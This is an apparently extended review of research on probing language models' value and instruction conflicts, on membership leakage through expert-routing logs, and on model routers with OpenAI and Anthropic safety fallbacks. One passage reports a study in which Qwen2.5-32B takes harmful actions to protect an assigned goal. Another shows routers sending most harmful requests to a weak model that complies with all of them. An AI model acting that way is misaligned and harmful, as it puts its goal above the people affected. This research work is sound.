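Tan and colleagues studied a different risk in October 2026, that routing records could reveal whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Their experiments concern fine-tuning, where a company might use private documents, not the much larger initial training. They fine-tuned OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and LLaMA-MoE-v2 on scientific papers, code and encyclopedia articles. For each of the nine combinations of model and text type, they trained a classifier on separately fine-tuned copies of the model, where they knew which texts had been used, and applied it to a copy it hadn't seen.

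The baseline was a strong classifier that used only the model's output probabilities. Both classifiers had a threshold that wrongly identified 1% of texts not used in training as training data. In all nine combinations, adding each expert's average routing weight raised the share of training texts identified, by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points. For OLMoE and scientific papers, the share rose from 86.9% to 95.3%. The output probabilities alone revealed most of the training texts, so the routing records made an existing leak worse. An attacker in this setting also needs those probabilities and the public model from before fine-tuning.

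Freezing the router during fine-tuning didn't help. The gain was 9.0 points with the router frozen, compared with 8.4 when it was trainable. A router's scores depend on the activations it receives, and fine-tuning changes those even when the router is frozen. The routing weights therefore reflect part of what fine-tuning did to the rest of the model.

Limiting the routing records only partly reduced the leak. Tan and colleagues found that logging which experts ran, without their weights, gave gains of 2.8 to 10.4 points, about the same as logging the full weights. For OLMoE and scientific papers, releasing only the weight of the single most-used expert cut the gain to 1.8 points. Adding enough noise to the weights to cut it to 1.6 points also lowered the correlation between the released and true weights to 0.59. None of the settings they tried removed the extra leak while keeping the records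 accurate. A developer who gives routing logs to an outside auditor should therefore treat them as confidential, even if they contain no text.

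## Reading which value will win in models without a value gate

When a user asks a chat model for a glowing review of a cafe the user has never visited, the model can write the review, refuse, or offer something in between. Each option gives up some honesty or some helpfulness. Unlike ArmoRM, an ordinary chat model has no gate that outputs a weight for each value, so researchers have to infer from its activations which value will win. They usually collect many responses to such requests, label each by the value it favored, and train a probe to predict the label.

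Ten values form 45 pairs, so training a separate probe for each pair would require many labeled responses. If conflicts between different pairs share enough structure inside the model, one probe could cover many of them.

### From pairs of values to one axis

*Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026) tested this idea on 16 conflicts among ten values in five open models. It used 379 requests that each put two values in tension without naming them, such as a request for help knocking down a wasp nest. A system prompt stated which value should take priority, and a second version reversed the order. Each model answered every version several times. Kimi K2.6, another language model, then scored from 0 to 100 how well each answer preserved each value. The outcome $y$ is the first value's score minus the second's, so it is positive when the answer favors the first value.

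The method has four steps:

1. For each pair of values $i$ and $j$, fit a linear formula that predicts $y$ from the activation. Its coefficients, scaled to length one, form a direction $w_{ij}$.
2. Find the single axis $a$ that best captures what these directions have in common.
3. Give each value a number called a loading, $\lambda_i$. The loadings sum to zero, and the gap between two loadings should match the projection of that pair's direction onto the axis as closely as possible.
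4. For a new activation $h$, multiply the loading gap by the activation's position on the axis. The result is the priority margin, $m_{ij}$, and a positive margin predicts that value $i$ will win.

$$\min_{\lambda} \sum_{(i,j)} \big(a\cdot w_{ij} - (\lambda_i - \lambda_j)\big)^2, \qquad m_{ij} = (\lambda_i - \lambda_j)\,(a\cdot h)$$

Suppose the researchers have labels for honesty against helpfulness and for harmlessness against helpfulness, but none for honesty against harmlessness. If the directions for the two labeled pairs project onto the shared axis at 0.5 and 0.4, the loadings are 0.2 for honesty, 0.1 for harmlessness and −0.3 for helpfulness.

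| Pair | Loading gap | Margin when $a\cdot h = 2$ | Margin when $a\cdot h = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty over helpfulness | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Harmlessness over helpfulness | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Honesty over harmlessness (no labels) | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The last row is a prediction for a pair that nobody labeled. It is also the most fragile, because its gap is a small difference between two larger numbers. If the projection for harmlessness over helpfulness had been 0.6 instead of 0.4, the predicted order of honesty and harmlessness would reverse.

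With one axis, all three margins change sign together, so the method can express only one ranking of the values and its exact opposite. (Che and Wu first subtract the average activation for each pair and each version of the priority instruction, so the sign is relative to what is typical for that kind of conflict.) The method allows more axes, but adding a second hardly improved the predictions.

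### How well the margin predicts the outcome

Che and Wu used AUROC (0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect) to measure how well their method detected answers that broke the stated priority. In the main test, they left out one pair at a time, learned the axis and loadings from the others, and predicted the outcomes for the missing pair. The average AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 across models. They calculated it separately for each version of the priority instruction, so which value the instruction favored could not raise the score. They also excluded pairs for which the instruction alone settled most outcomes.

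These scores used activations averaged over the whole answer, so the method detected an outcome that had already happened. A simpler readout, based on the average difference in activations between refusals and other answers, did nearly as well in the smallest model. In the three other models that refused often enough to test, the shared axis was better by 0.07 to 0.15.

The loadings also don't measure how strongly a model prioritizes a value, even when the AUROC is high. With one axis at one layer, the ranking of answers depends only on which value has the higher loading, not on how much higher it is. In Qwen2.5-14B, the loadings for honesty and privacy differed by only 0.007, yet the AUROC for that pair was 0.93.

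Predicting the outcome before the answer begins would be more useful for monitoring. To do this, Che and Wu kept an axis learned from other pairs but fit its coefficient on labels from the target pair. They tested three pairs in three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Basis for the prediction | AUROC before the answer begins | AUROC from the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared axis, fitted with the pair's labels | 0.79–0.88 | 0.87–0.92 |
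| Text classifier that counts words | 0.68–0.70 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Only which value the instruction favors | 0.69–0.72 | same |

The text classifier was a weak baseline at the start of the answer, where it did no better than a rule based only on which value the instruction favored. It was trained on at most 50 different requests per pair, too few to predict from word counts which new requests would lead a model to break the priority. A capable language model that read the same prompt would be a stronger baseline.

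The results on requests without a priority instruction are more convincing. Readouts trained on prompts with an instruction still predicted the outcome before the answer began, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.79, while the text classifier fell to about chance (0.47 to 0.54). Once both could use the whole answer, the readouts' smallest advantage over the text classifier was 0.004.

### What the shared axis seems to measure

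Che and Wu also used the directions to steer Qwen2.5-7B. At layer 12, they set the activation's component along a direction to a fixed high or low value at every token, and compared the judged outcomes. Directions composed without the target pair's labels shifted the outcome by an average of 42.8 points, on a scale from −100 to 100. Directions fitted to the target pair shifted it by 59.0 points, and random directions by 3.2. The outcome shifted the intended way for all eight pairs, though only slightly for honesty against wellbeing.

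Steering with a direction fitted to one pair of values also affected other pairs, shifting the outcome by more than 10 points in 86% of cases. The shared axis alone worked about as well as each pair's own direction. Steering toward privacy over autonomy would therefore probably also change how the model handles honesty.

The axis may mostly reflect a broad contrast between doing what the user wants and holding back. The nine pairs in the original set that involve helpfulness or autonomy had projections of 0.33 to 0.65 onto it. Pairs of protective values, such as honesty against privacy, had projections no larger than 0.32, and some were close to zero.

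The method fails most often on conflicts between protective values. Che and Wu used their original ten labeled pairs to predict the order of values in six such conflicts before collecting labels for them. They correctly placed non-manipulation above wellbeing in the two larger Qwen models, but they reversed the order for two pairs, honesty–privacy and fairness–privacy. Privacy and fairness had each appeared in only one labeled pair, so any error in that pair directly affected the value's loading. When the analysis was repeated on resampled requests, the predicted order of honesty and privacy was wrong 88% of the time for Qwen2.5-14B and 85% of the time for Mistral.

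Adding the new pairs helped unevenly. The predicted order of honesty and privacy then matched the observed one in 97% of resamples for Qwen2.5-14B, but in only 51% for Mistral, which is about chance. More labeled pairs can correct a reversed order, but a pair whose direction is almost perpendicular to the axis, such as fairness and privacy in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral, needs another axis. There is also less evidence on the new pairs, because the judge saw a clear winner in only 46% of the Qwen models' answers, compared with 81% for the original pairs.

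Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, found a similar mixture of shared and conflict-specific structure with different data. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for six moral concerns, such as care and authority, and for dilemmas that set two of them against each other. In a small open model, the directions for the two concerns accounted for about 12% of the squared length of a dilemma's direction. That was 2.7 times the share explained by directions for unrelated concerns, but it left 88% unexplained. OLMoE gave almost the same result. These probes distinguish dilemmas from neutral sentences and don't predict which concern wins, so they test only whether the representations combine.

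### Conflicts between system and user instructions

Value conflicts need a judge to decide which side won, and the judge can be wrong. Some conflicts between instructions are easier to score because a computer program can check the result. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built 41 conflicts between the system prompt, normally written by a developer, and the user's message. For example, one asks for JSON, a data format, and the other for plain English. They ran every conflict in both directions, so each instruction appeared in the system prompt half the time.

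All eight models tested followed a single instruction at least 94% of the time. When instructions conflicted, the share of responses that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% in Llama-3.1-8B to 96%. Putting an instruction in the system prompt seemed to make Llama-3.1-8B less likely to follow it. The model followed the system prompt 29 percentage points less often than it followed the first of two conflicting instructions in a user's message.

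A linear probe on its activations at the last token of the prompt nevertheless predicted which instruction would win, with a balanced accuracy of 0.97. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two outcomes, so always guessing the more common one scores 0.5. The same kind of probe reached 0.95 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.93 on GPT-OSS-20B.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared the probe with a classifier that used only which conflict the prompt contained, how each instruction was phrased, and which of the two was in the system prompt. This classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80 on Llama-3.1-8B, because the model nearly always resolved some conflicts the same way. The activations therefore added 17 points over this baseline, although the probe scored 47 points above chance.

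Even 17 points may be an overestimate. The surface classifier adds up a separate effect for each fact, so it can't represent combinations of facts. Suppose a model writes JSON whenever either instruction asks for it, and does the same with the past tense. Suppose also that the first direction of the test puts the JSON instruction in the system prompt and the past-tense instruction in the user's message. The system prompt then wins the JSON conflict only in the first direction and the tense conflict only in the second. The classifier can't learn anything from these two conflicts, because neither the conflict nor the direction has an effect on its own. A lookup table with four entries, one for each conflict in each direction, would predict every outcome.

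A probe could also succeed by detecting such combinations, without finding a general signal that the system prompt wins. Tests across categories of conflict suggest that this happens to some extent. Probes trained on one category, such as formatting, and tested on another averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.50 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.56 on GPT-OSS-20B, close to chance. Probes trained and tested on the same category averaged only 0.68 and 0.65.

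### What the wording already predicts

Classifiers that use only the text are often strong baselines for other behaviors too. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares probes for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, with a classifier based on the words in the response. The probes' AUROC was higher by 0.01 to 0.03 in Gemma-3-12B and by 0.03 to 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B. For toxic text, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports 0.903 for a word-based classifier, compared with 0.926 and 0.952 for activation probes on two models. Without these baselines, a reader would credit the activations with information that is mostly visible in the text.

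Single words can also mislead researchers about what a component does. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested this in 14 models with pairs of short phrases that differ by one to three tokens. The difference is moral in some pairs, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and concerns prudence, manners, taste or evidence in others. Five people who didn't know the intended categories checked the pairs. The researchers then had the models complete each phrase twice, once ending in "is morally" and once ending in "is".

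The SAE features that had seemed to represent morality responded mostly to the word "morally". Liga and colleagues also located attention heads that shifted the models' moral answers. These heads accounted for the same share of the effect on other kinds of judgment when "morally" was present, and nearly the same share when it was absent.

Removing these heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios on a separate ethics benchmark by 37% to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%. The models also use these heads to judge rude remarks and risky shortcuts, so it would be wrong to call them moral heads.

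### Readable directions that don't control the outcome

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also tried to make Llama-3.1-8B follow the system prompt. They trained separate probes for four of the 41 conflicts, averaged the probes' directions, and added the result to the activations at layer 12. This raised the share of responses that followed the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. Adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 15.6%.

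The formula for the best-separating direction suggests one reason for this. With $\mu_s$ and $\mu_u$ for the average activations when the system prompt and the user win, and $\Sigma$ for the covariance within each group, the direction is

$$\theta = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_s - \mu_u)$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to parts of the activation that vary little. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, which vary independently. When the system prompt wins, the first is higher by 2 on average and the second by 0.2. Their standard deviations within each group are 2 and 0.1. The formula divides each difference by the variance, which gives 2/4 = 0.5 for the first and 0.2/0.01 = 20 for the second, so the direction points almost entirely along the second.

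The second number is better for classification, because the groups differ by two standard deviations on it and by only one on the first. But if later layers respond mainly to the first number, steering along this direction will barely change the response. In Llama-3.1-8B, three methods of fitting a probe gave directions with average cosine similarities of only 0.02 to 0.30, although all three predicted the outcome with balanced accuracy of at least 0.81. Very different directions can therefore predict the outcome well, and the one a probe finds isn't necessarily the one the model uses.

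Steering results need checking as well. At one setting, the checking program counted 27.6% of responses as following the system prompt even though 98.3% of responses were repetition loops. The figures of 0.132, 0.530 and 0.156 exclude such broken text, but other errors can remain. In one steered response, the model avoided the past tense by switching to the future, which the program counted as the present tense. The successful steering direction also had almost no effect in two of the eight combinations of conflict and direction. All four conflicts concern format or wording, and it isn't known whether the same approach would work for safety rules.

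Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, describe a case in which steering failed altogether. People often take different risks depending on whether an earlier gain or loss is final or still on paper. In Gemma 3 4B, a direction at layer 18 distinguished the two situations, including in new prompts. Bets, on a scale of 1 to 1,000, were also about 84 Swiss francs larger for each standard deviation along this direction. After the researchers controlled for features of the prompt, such as its subject and the amount at stake, the difference fell to about 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant.

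Steering confirmed that the direction had little control over the bets. Pushing the activations toward "final" and pushing them toward "on paper" both raised the average bet slightly, by 7 to 15 francs, and the median change was zero at every steering strength. If the direction controlled risk-taking, one push should have raised the bets and the other lowered them.

A direction can also control something other than what its name suggests. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) found early signals of how a model would resolve conflicts between instructions. But when Zeng steered with directions based on social cues such as authority, the model became more likely to follow instructions regardless of who gave them. To show that a direction favors the system prompt, researchers have to measure obedience to the user as well.

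### Probes for single values

Detecting whether a value is present is simpler than predicting which value will win a conflict. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ten values, including equality, curiosity and discipline, in six open models. GPT-4o wrote general statements about each value, and unrelated statements for comparison. Each model explained the statements in its own words, and GPT-4o rated how relevant each word of the explanations was to the value. A linear probe then learned to predict these ratings from the model's activations.

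The probes also worked on concrete stories and on reasoning about decisions. For instance, the curiosity probe should respond to a story about children deciphering a hidden diary, even though the story never mentions curiosity. In all six models, texts about a value activated that value's probe more than the probes for other values. The probes therefore detect more than the value's name, though related words such as "discovered" could still contribute to the activation.

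A high score on the equality probe shows that a text concerns equality, not that equality will win. A request that sets equality against discipline might score high on both probes. Comparing the two scores wouldn't show which value will win, because the probes were trained on separate ratings and a score of 3 need not mean the same on both.

Adding a probe's direction to the activations changed how often the models judged a story relevant to the value and which of two actions they chose, but it had no effect on their judgments of abstract statements. Zhang, Kang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors. A more ordinary explanation, which they partly acknowledge, is that the models were already nearly certain about the abstract statements, whereas the tests on stories left out near-certain cases. A change in log-odds that raises a probability from 50% to 73% raises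 one of 99% only to 99.6%.

*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that chooses the relevant values automatically. A separate model, which estimates whether one statement follows from another, scores how relevant each of 31 values is to the request, and the system keeps the top six. The choice is therefore not read from the answering model's activations. A language model then writes one comment per value, with its activations steered toward that value, and a main model combines the comments.

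The selected values are easy to inspect. For a scenario about destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from cancer, the system selected benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, harmfulness, utilitarianism and achievement, with scores between 0.85 and 0.94. The benchmark's own list for this scenario includes property rights and environmental protection, which don't clearly match any of the six. A separate model assigns the scores, which measure each value's relevance, not the priority the answering model would give it.

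Selecting values affected the answers less than its role in the design suggests. On a healthcare benchmark, answers based on the selected values covered 36.7% of the benchmark's values, averaged over six main models, compared with 34.7% for six random values and 36.3% for a fixed set of ten. Selection helped more when the aim was to match the spread of opinion in a population. An auditor reading the list of selected values would therefore learn which values the system was instructed to consider, but not how much each one influenced the final answer.

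### How the answer changes with the question

Researchers who probe for a model's priorities assume that those priorities are reasonably stable. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' answers to a standard values questionnaire with their responses to concrete dilemmas. In the dilemmas, benevolence and tradition gained relative priority in all ten models, while conformity and power lost it in nine. The models also adapted readily to assigned roles. In 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, the value scored highest when the prompt assigned a role that supported it, lower with no role, and lowest with a role that opposed it. GPT-4o did the scoring, and it agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with one another.

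In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) varied only how they presented each conflict to Qwen2.5-32B. In each one, the model could protect an assigned goal only by doing something harmful. When they stated the conflicts in a few lines, a fairly simple rule that added a score for the goal's importance and a score for the harm's severity explained about 56% of the variation in the model's choices on new conflicts. As with Che and Wu's loadings, one number per item explained much of the pattern, but far from all of it.

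The researchers then embedded 94 of the conflicts in fictional scenarios and varied how the model had to respond.

| How the model encountered the conflict and responded | Harmful outcomes (%) |
|---|---|
| Read all the facts and picked one of two labels | 37.5 |
| Read all the facts and described its next action | 47.8 |
| Read all the facts and called a software tool | 73.8 |
| Acted in a mailbox, with the facts and the harmful option stated | 45.3 |
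| Acted in a mailbox, with the facts visible but the option unstated | 25.4 |
| Acted in a mailbox and had to find the facts | 2.8 |

The same conflicts led to harm almost twice as often when the model called a tool as when it picked a label. The 2.8% in the last row is low largely because the model neither took the harmful action nor refused it in 84% of those runs. Among the runs in which it did one or the other, roughly one in six ended in harm.

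The fictional scenarios also changed the model's choices between two labels. If $d$ is the log-odds of the harmful choice, the researchers found approximately

$$d_{\text{scenario}} = -7.5 + 1.1\, d_{\text{short}}$$

A conflict with log-odds of 5 in the short version (a 99% chance of harm) would have log-odds of about −2 in the scenario (a 12% chance). The order of the conflicts changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.69. If a probe's scores followed the short version, it could still rank the conflicts in the scenarios fairly well while badly overestimating the risk in most of them. AUROC would not reveal the error because it depends only on the ranking. An auditor who wants an alarm at a given level of risk would have to set its threshold using outcomes from the format in which the model will run.

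## Routers that decide which model answers a request

Knowing how one model settles a conflict between values is of limited use if a different model may write the answer. A request-level router may choose among models that differ in ability, in how readily they refuse and in how they talk to someone in distress. The same request might therefore get a full answer from a permissive model, a refusal from a cautious one or a weaker attempt from a less capable one, even if nobody designed the router with values in mind.

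These routers are in one respect easier to inspect than the ones inside a model, because each makes a single choice among named models that outsiders can often test separately. But even when the operator discloses which model the router chose, that doesn't explain why the router chose it.

### Routers that trade cost against quality

Most published research concerns routers that try to save money. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, describe the goal as finding the routing rule $R$ that maximizes

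$$\lambda\, Q(R) - C(R)$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the answers, $C$ is their cost and $\lambda$ sets how much quality is worth. Suppose a strong model's answer has a quality of 0.9 and costs 1, while a weak model's has a quality of 0.8 and costs 0.1. With $\lambda$ at 5, the weak model wins by 3.9 to 3.5. With $\lambda$ at 10, the strong model wins by 8.0 to 7.9. The formula has no term for whether anyone should answer the request at all.

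A router has to estimate quality before it sees any answer. RouteLLM, a family of open-source routers, estimates the probability that people would prefer the strong model's answer to a query $q$, and uses the strong model if that probability reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$P(\text{strong model preferred} \mid q) \ge \tau$$

RouteLLM's developers trained it on 80,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers and 120,000 synthetic ones. Kassem and colleagues tested three versions of RouteLLM and two commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models from many companies. The table shows how often each router chose the stronger of its two models.

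| Router | Simple arithmetic (%) | Easy coding problems (%) | Harmful requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorization | 100 | 99.8 | 4 |
| RouteLLM, BERT classifier | 98 | 100 | 8 |
| RouteLLM, language model | 100 | 100 | 48 |
| Bedrock, Meta models | 70 | 24 | 69.3 |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | 64 | 7 | 10 |

Kassem and colleagues chose arithmetic and coding problems that a weak model could answer as well as a strong one, so the RouteLLM versions were responding to the subject rather than the difficulty. When the researchers added mathematical or coding keywords to other kinds of requests that had gone to the weak model, 98% of the routing decisions changed, which supports this reading.

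The last column shows that a router can determine how safe the answers are even if it doesn't assess safety. In that experiment, the weak model, Mistral-7B, complied with every harmful request, while GPT-4o refused all of them unless the researchers disguised them with persuasive arguments. Sending 96% of undisguised harmful requests to Mistral-7B would produce harmful answers to about 96% of them, compared with none if GPT-4o answered everything. The test used only 50 harmful requests, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

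The paper's account of the cause is inconsistent. In one place, it links the routing to harmful examples in the training data that closely resemble the test requests. In another, it describes most such examples as favoring the strong model, which should have had the opposite effect. People comparing chatbots may have preferred a weak model's answer to a strong model's refusal, though Kassem and colleagues don't test this. The router would then have learned that the weak model does better on harmful requests.

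### Whether rewording changes the choice

*RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ranks 12 routers on accuracy, cost and several other measures, none of which concerns values. To test robustness, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 420 questions by paraphrasing them, restructuring the grammar, swapping in synonyms or adding typing errors. They measured the share of questions for which a router picked the same model before and after, and describe robustness as "uniformly low" across commercial and academic routers. But they told GPT-4o to make the paraphrases look almost unrecognizable, and ordinary rewording would probably change fewer decisions.

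The measure also depends on things other than good judgment. A router that always picked the same model would get a perfect score, and one that chose at random would be consistent half the time with two models but about 4% of the time with 26.

Kassem and colleagues could easily change RouteLLM's decisions, yet it ranked first for robustness, possibly because it sent nearly every question to the same model. In one of RouterArena's tables, RouteLLM's accuracy is 47.0%, the same as that of Mixtral, the weaker of its two models, working alone. Another table gives RouteLLM 62%, so this explanation is only a possibility. An auditor who measures stability should also record how often the router picks each model, because a router that almost always picks the same one can appear robust.

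RouterArena has no robustness figure for the router built into GPT-5. Lu and colleagues explain that the test can't be run on some commercial routers because they don't reveal which model they selected. Both studies show that a router's choice can follow surface features of a request, but they don't show whether safety routers share this weakness, because neither examined a router that a company uses to protect vulnerable users or prevent misuse.

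### OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations

In September 2025, OpenAI began routing some ChatGPT messages by their emotional content. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between quick chat models and reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. On September 2, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected. It gave the example of conversations in which its system detects signs of acute distress.

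OpenAI's reason was that reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests and had been harder to manipulate. heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* also mentions lawsuits in the United States over the suicide of a teenager whom ChatGPT had allegedly offered to help write a suicide note.

By the end of the month, OpenAI was testing a system that responded to more than acute distress. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such situations when conversations touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". Routing happened separately for each message, so a later message could return to the model the user had chosen. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

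Many users objected that they got no notice of the routing, and others found the system patronizing. The Decoder reported that users had traced some messages to a model labeled "gpt-5-chat-safety", and that harmless personal or emotional messages often went there. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that paying customers could not turn the routing off, and that one called the model menu "basically UI theater".

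Telling users about a switch only when they ask is a weak form of disclosure, because they have to suspect one before asking. The router also chose a model separately for each message, so it could send the user's question to a different model from the one that wrote the earlier response. Unless the system kept a record of earlier choices, an accurate answer might name only the model answering the question.

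Within weeks, OpenAI changed which model received sensitive messages. According to the October 3 entry in its *ChatGPT release notes*, an update had made GPT-5 Instant, the quick model, as good as the reasoning model in conversations about distress. From then on, sensitive messages went to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected automatic routing or a model without reasoning. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the same arrangement. A log that recorded only "safety switch" would not show that the model answering in October was different from the one in September.

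OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. This figure measures how the model that receives the messages responds, not how often the router misses someone in distress or reroutes someone who isn't.

### What applies to ChatGPT in late 2026

OpenAI has since removed most of the automatic switching that ran alongside the safety router. In December 2025, it stopped automatically switching Free and Go users to reasoning models, and it did the same for Plus and Pro users on September 14, 2026. Between those dates, it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT and, in August 2026, announced that one model now gave Plus and Pro users both quick and reasoned answers.

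The September 14 entry nevertheless adds that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes", and the release notes for the following six weeks announce no end to this. The October version of OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* contained a similar sentence. By late November OpenAI had removed it, along with the rest of a passage about automatic switching on Plus and Pro. The company may only have been deleting text about a discontinued feature. Safety switching therefore probably still exists, but the current help page doesn't mention it. Neither the September note nor the October page specifies what triggers it or which model takes over.

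OpenAI has also moved some of this work into the default model. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes training the model to notice risk that builds up over a conversation. It also introduces safety summaries, short notes about earlier conversations that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. On GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, the changes improved safe responses by 39% in difficult test cases about suicide and self-harm and by 52% in those about harming others. With these summaries, two people can send the same words to the same model and get different answers, even though a record of which model answered would be the same for both.

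OpenAI handles cybersecurity and biology requests differently. On some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI may tell the user that a request needs extra safety checks and offer a retry on a faster model that may be less capable, so the user makes the switch. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the switch is automatic. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a developer's blog post, describes a classifier that sends suspicious cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.2, an older model. Codex displays a notice, and the developer's logs contain the name of the model that answered.

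Repeated flags can lead Codex to reroute all of an account's requests, according to Vaughan. Users have also complained about unexplained downgrades in ChatGPT. Someone replying in the OpenAI forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* said that account activity can temporarily limit a paying customer's access to some models, but declined to give details of the checks. The text of the current request therefore can't fully explain these decisions, because account activity is also part of the input.

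### Anthropic's fallback from Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a router meant to keep the model's strongest abilities away from a few dangerous uses. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check every request, and a flagged request usually falls back to a less capable Claude model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results, stored memories and material from connected apps. Text that the user never typed can therefore cause a fallback.

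The rules depend on the model the user starts with. The table combines that help page, as of October 2026, with Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, as of November.

| Flagged subject | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology, such as virology | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
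| Some work on developing frontier language models | An Opus model answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Distillation, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning | An Opus model answers | Blocked | Blocked |

Distillation means training another model on Claude's outputs. "Dual-use" requests could serve either beneficial or harmful purposes.

A classifier may reroute a virology question from Fable 5 to Opus 5, while the same question sent directly to Opus 5 stays there. Anthropic explains that Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 of the long research tasks that could create serious risk. The strictness of the rules therefore depends on how much each model could contribute to harm, not on a fixed judgment about the subject. The receiving model has its own safeguards and may still refuse, but it will often answer. In that case, the classifier has already made the cautious decision,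 and the main effect is that a less capable model answers the question.

Anthropic's apps notify the user that the model has switched and label the response with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the new model until the user switches back, whereas OpenAI's routing in 2025 worked message by message. Users can turn off automatic switching, but the classifiers stay on, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation instead of going to another model.

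### Reason codes for developers

Developers who use Claude through Anthropic's API have to request fallback themselves, or a flagged request comes back as a refusal. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide from launch day, lists three reason codes: "cyber", "bio" and "reasoning_extraction". A code shows that a classifier blocked the request and which one did so. The code can be missing, which can make a block hard to distinguish from a refusal by the model itself, because both produce the same general status. The guide tells developers to treat a refusal without a code as a generic refusal.

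When fallback is on, the response can contain a marker with the names of the model that stopped and the model that took over. But the marker doesn't always appear. After one fallback, later turns in a conversation can go straight to the model that took over without a new marker. A streamed response, which arrives piece by piece, also has no marker if the classifier blocks the request before any text appears. The usage record at the end of each response lists the models involved, and Bricken and colleagues recommend relying on it.

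A researcher evaluating Fable 5 who attributes every result to the model they requested would credit it with some answers from Opus. If the classifier intervenes partway through a streamed response, the receiving model continues from the text already written, so two models can write parts of a single answer. When several AI agents share a job, only the agent whose request was flagged switches away from Fable 5.

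### From a hidden safeguard to a visible one

The launch-day guide has no code for work on developing frontier language models, although Fable 5 already had a safeguard for it. WinBuzzer reported that this safeguard could weaken or alter an answer without notifying the user. It described the target as distillation, but the June 11 Anthropic post it reproduced refers to frontier model development.

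Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, an auditor would need to send about 10,000 typical requests to have a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, and would then probably mistake the result for an ordinary weak answer. People doing research on AI models were the most likely to encounter it. Dean Ball, a critic quoted by WinBuzzer, warned that it could silently damage their work, including his own. A hidden safeguard can also distort comparisons between models, because a deliberate restriction looks like a lack of ability.

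Anthropic apologized within days and conceded that it had made "the wrong trade-off". It announced that flagged requests of this kind would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as cybersecurity and biology requests already did. Anthropic warned that a visible safeguard might be easier to work around and might produce more false alarms while the company improved its classifiers. Because the fallback would be visible, researchers could now exclude affected answers from an evaluation.

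### The August change to the biology classifier

A fallback can be visible to users and still trigger on the wrong requests. At launch, Fable 5 sent almost all biology questions to a fallback model, including harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026), the company did this deliberately because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic, and a very broad classifier let it release the model for other uses weeks or months sooner.

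Harmful and beneficial biology can also look alike. Making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from components of snake venom. Anthropic therefore has the classifier flag some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin.

For the August update, Anthropic consulted internal and outside experts and rewrote the classifier's "constitution", a set of rules separating allowed from restricted content. It then used the rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolbook biology now mostly stay with Fable 5, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

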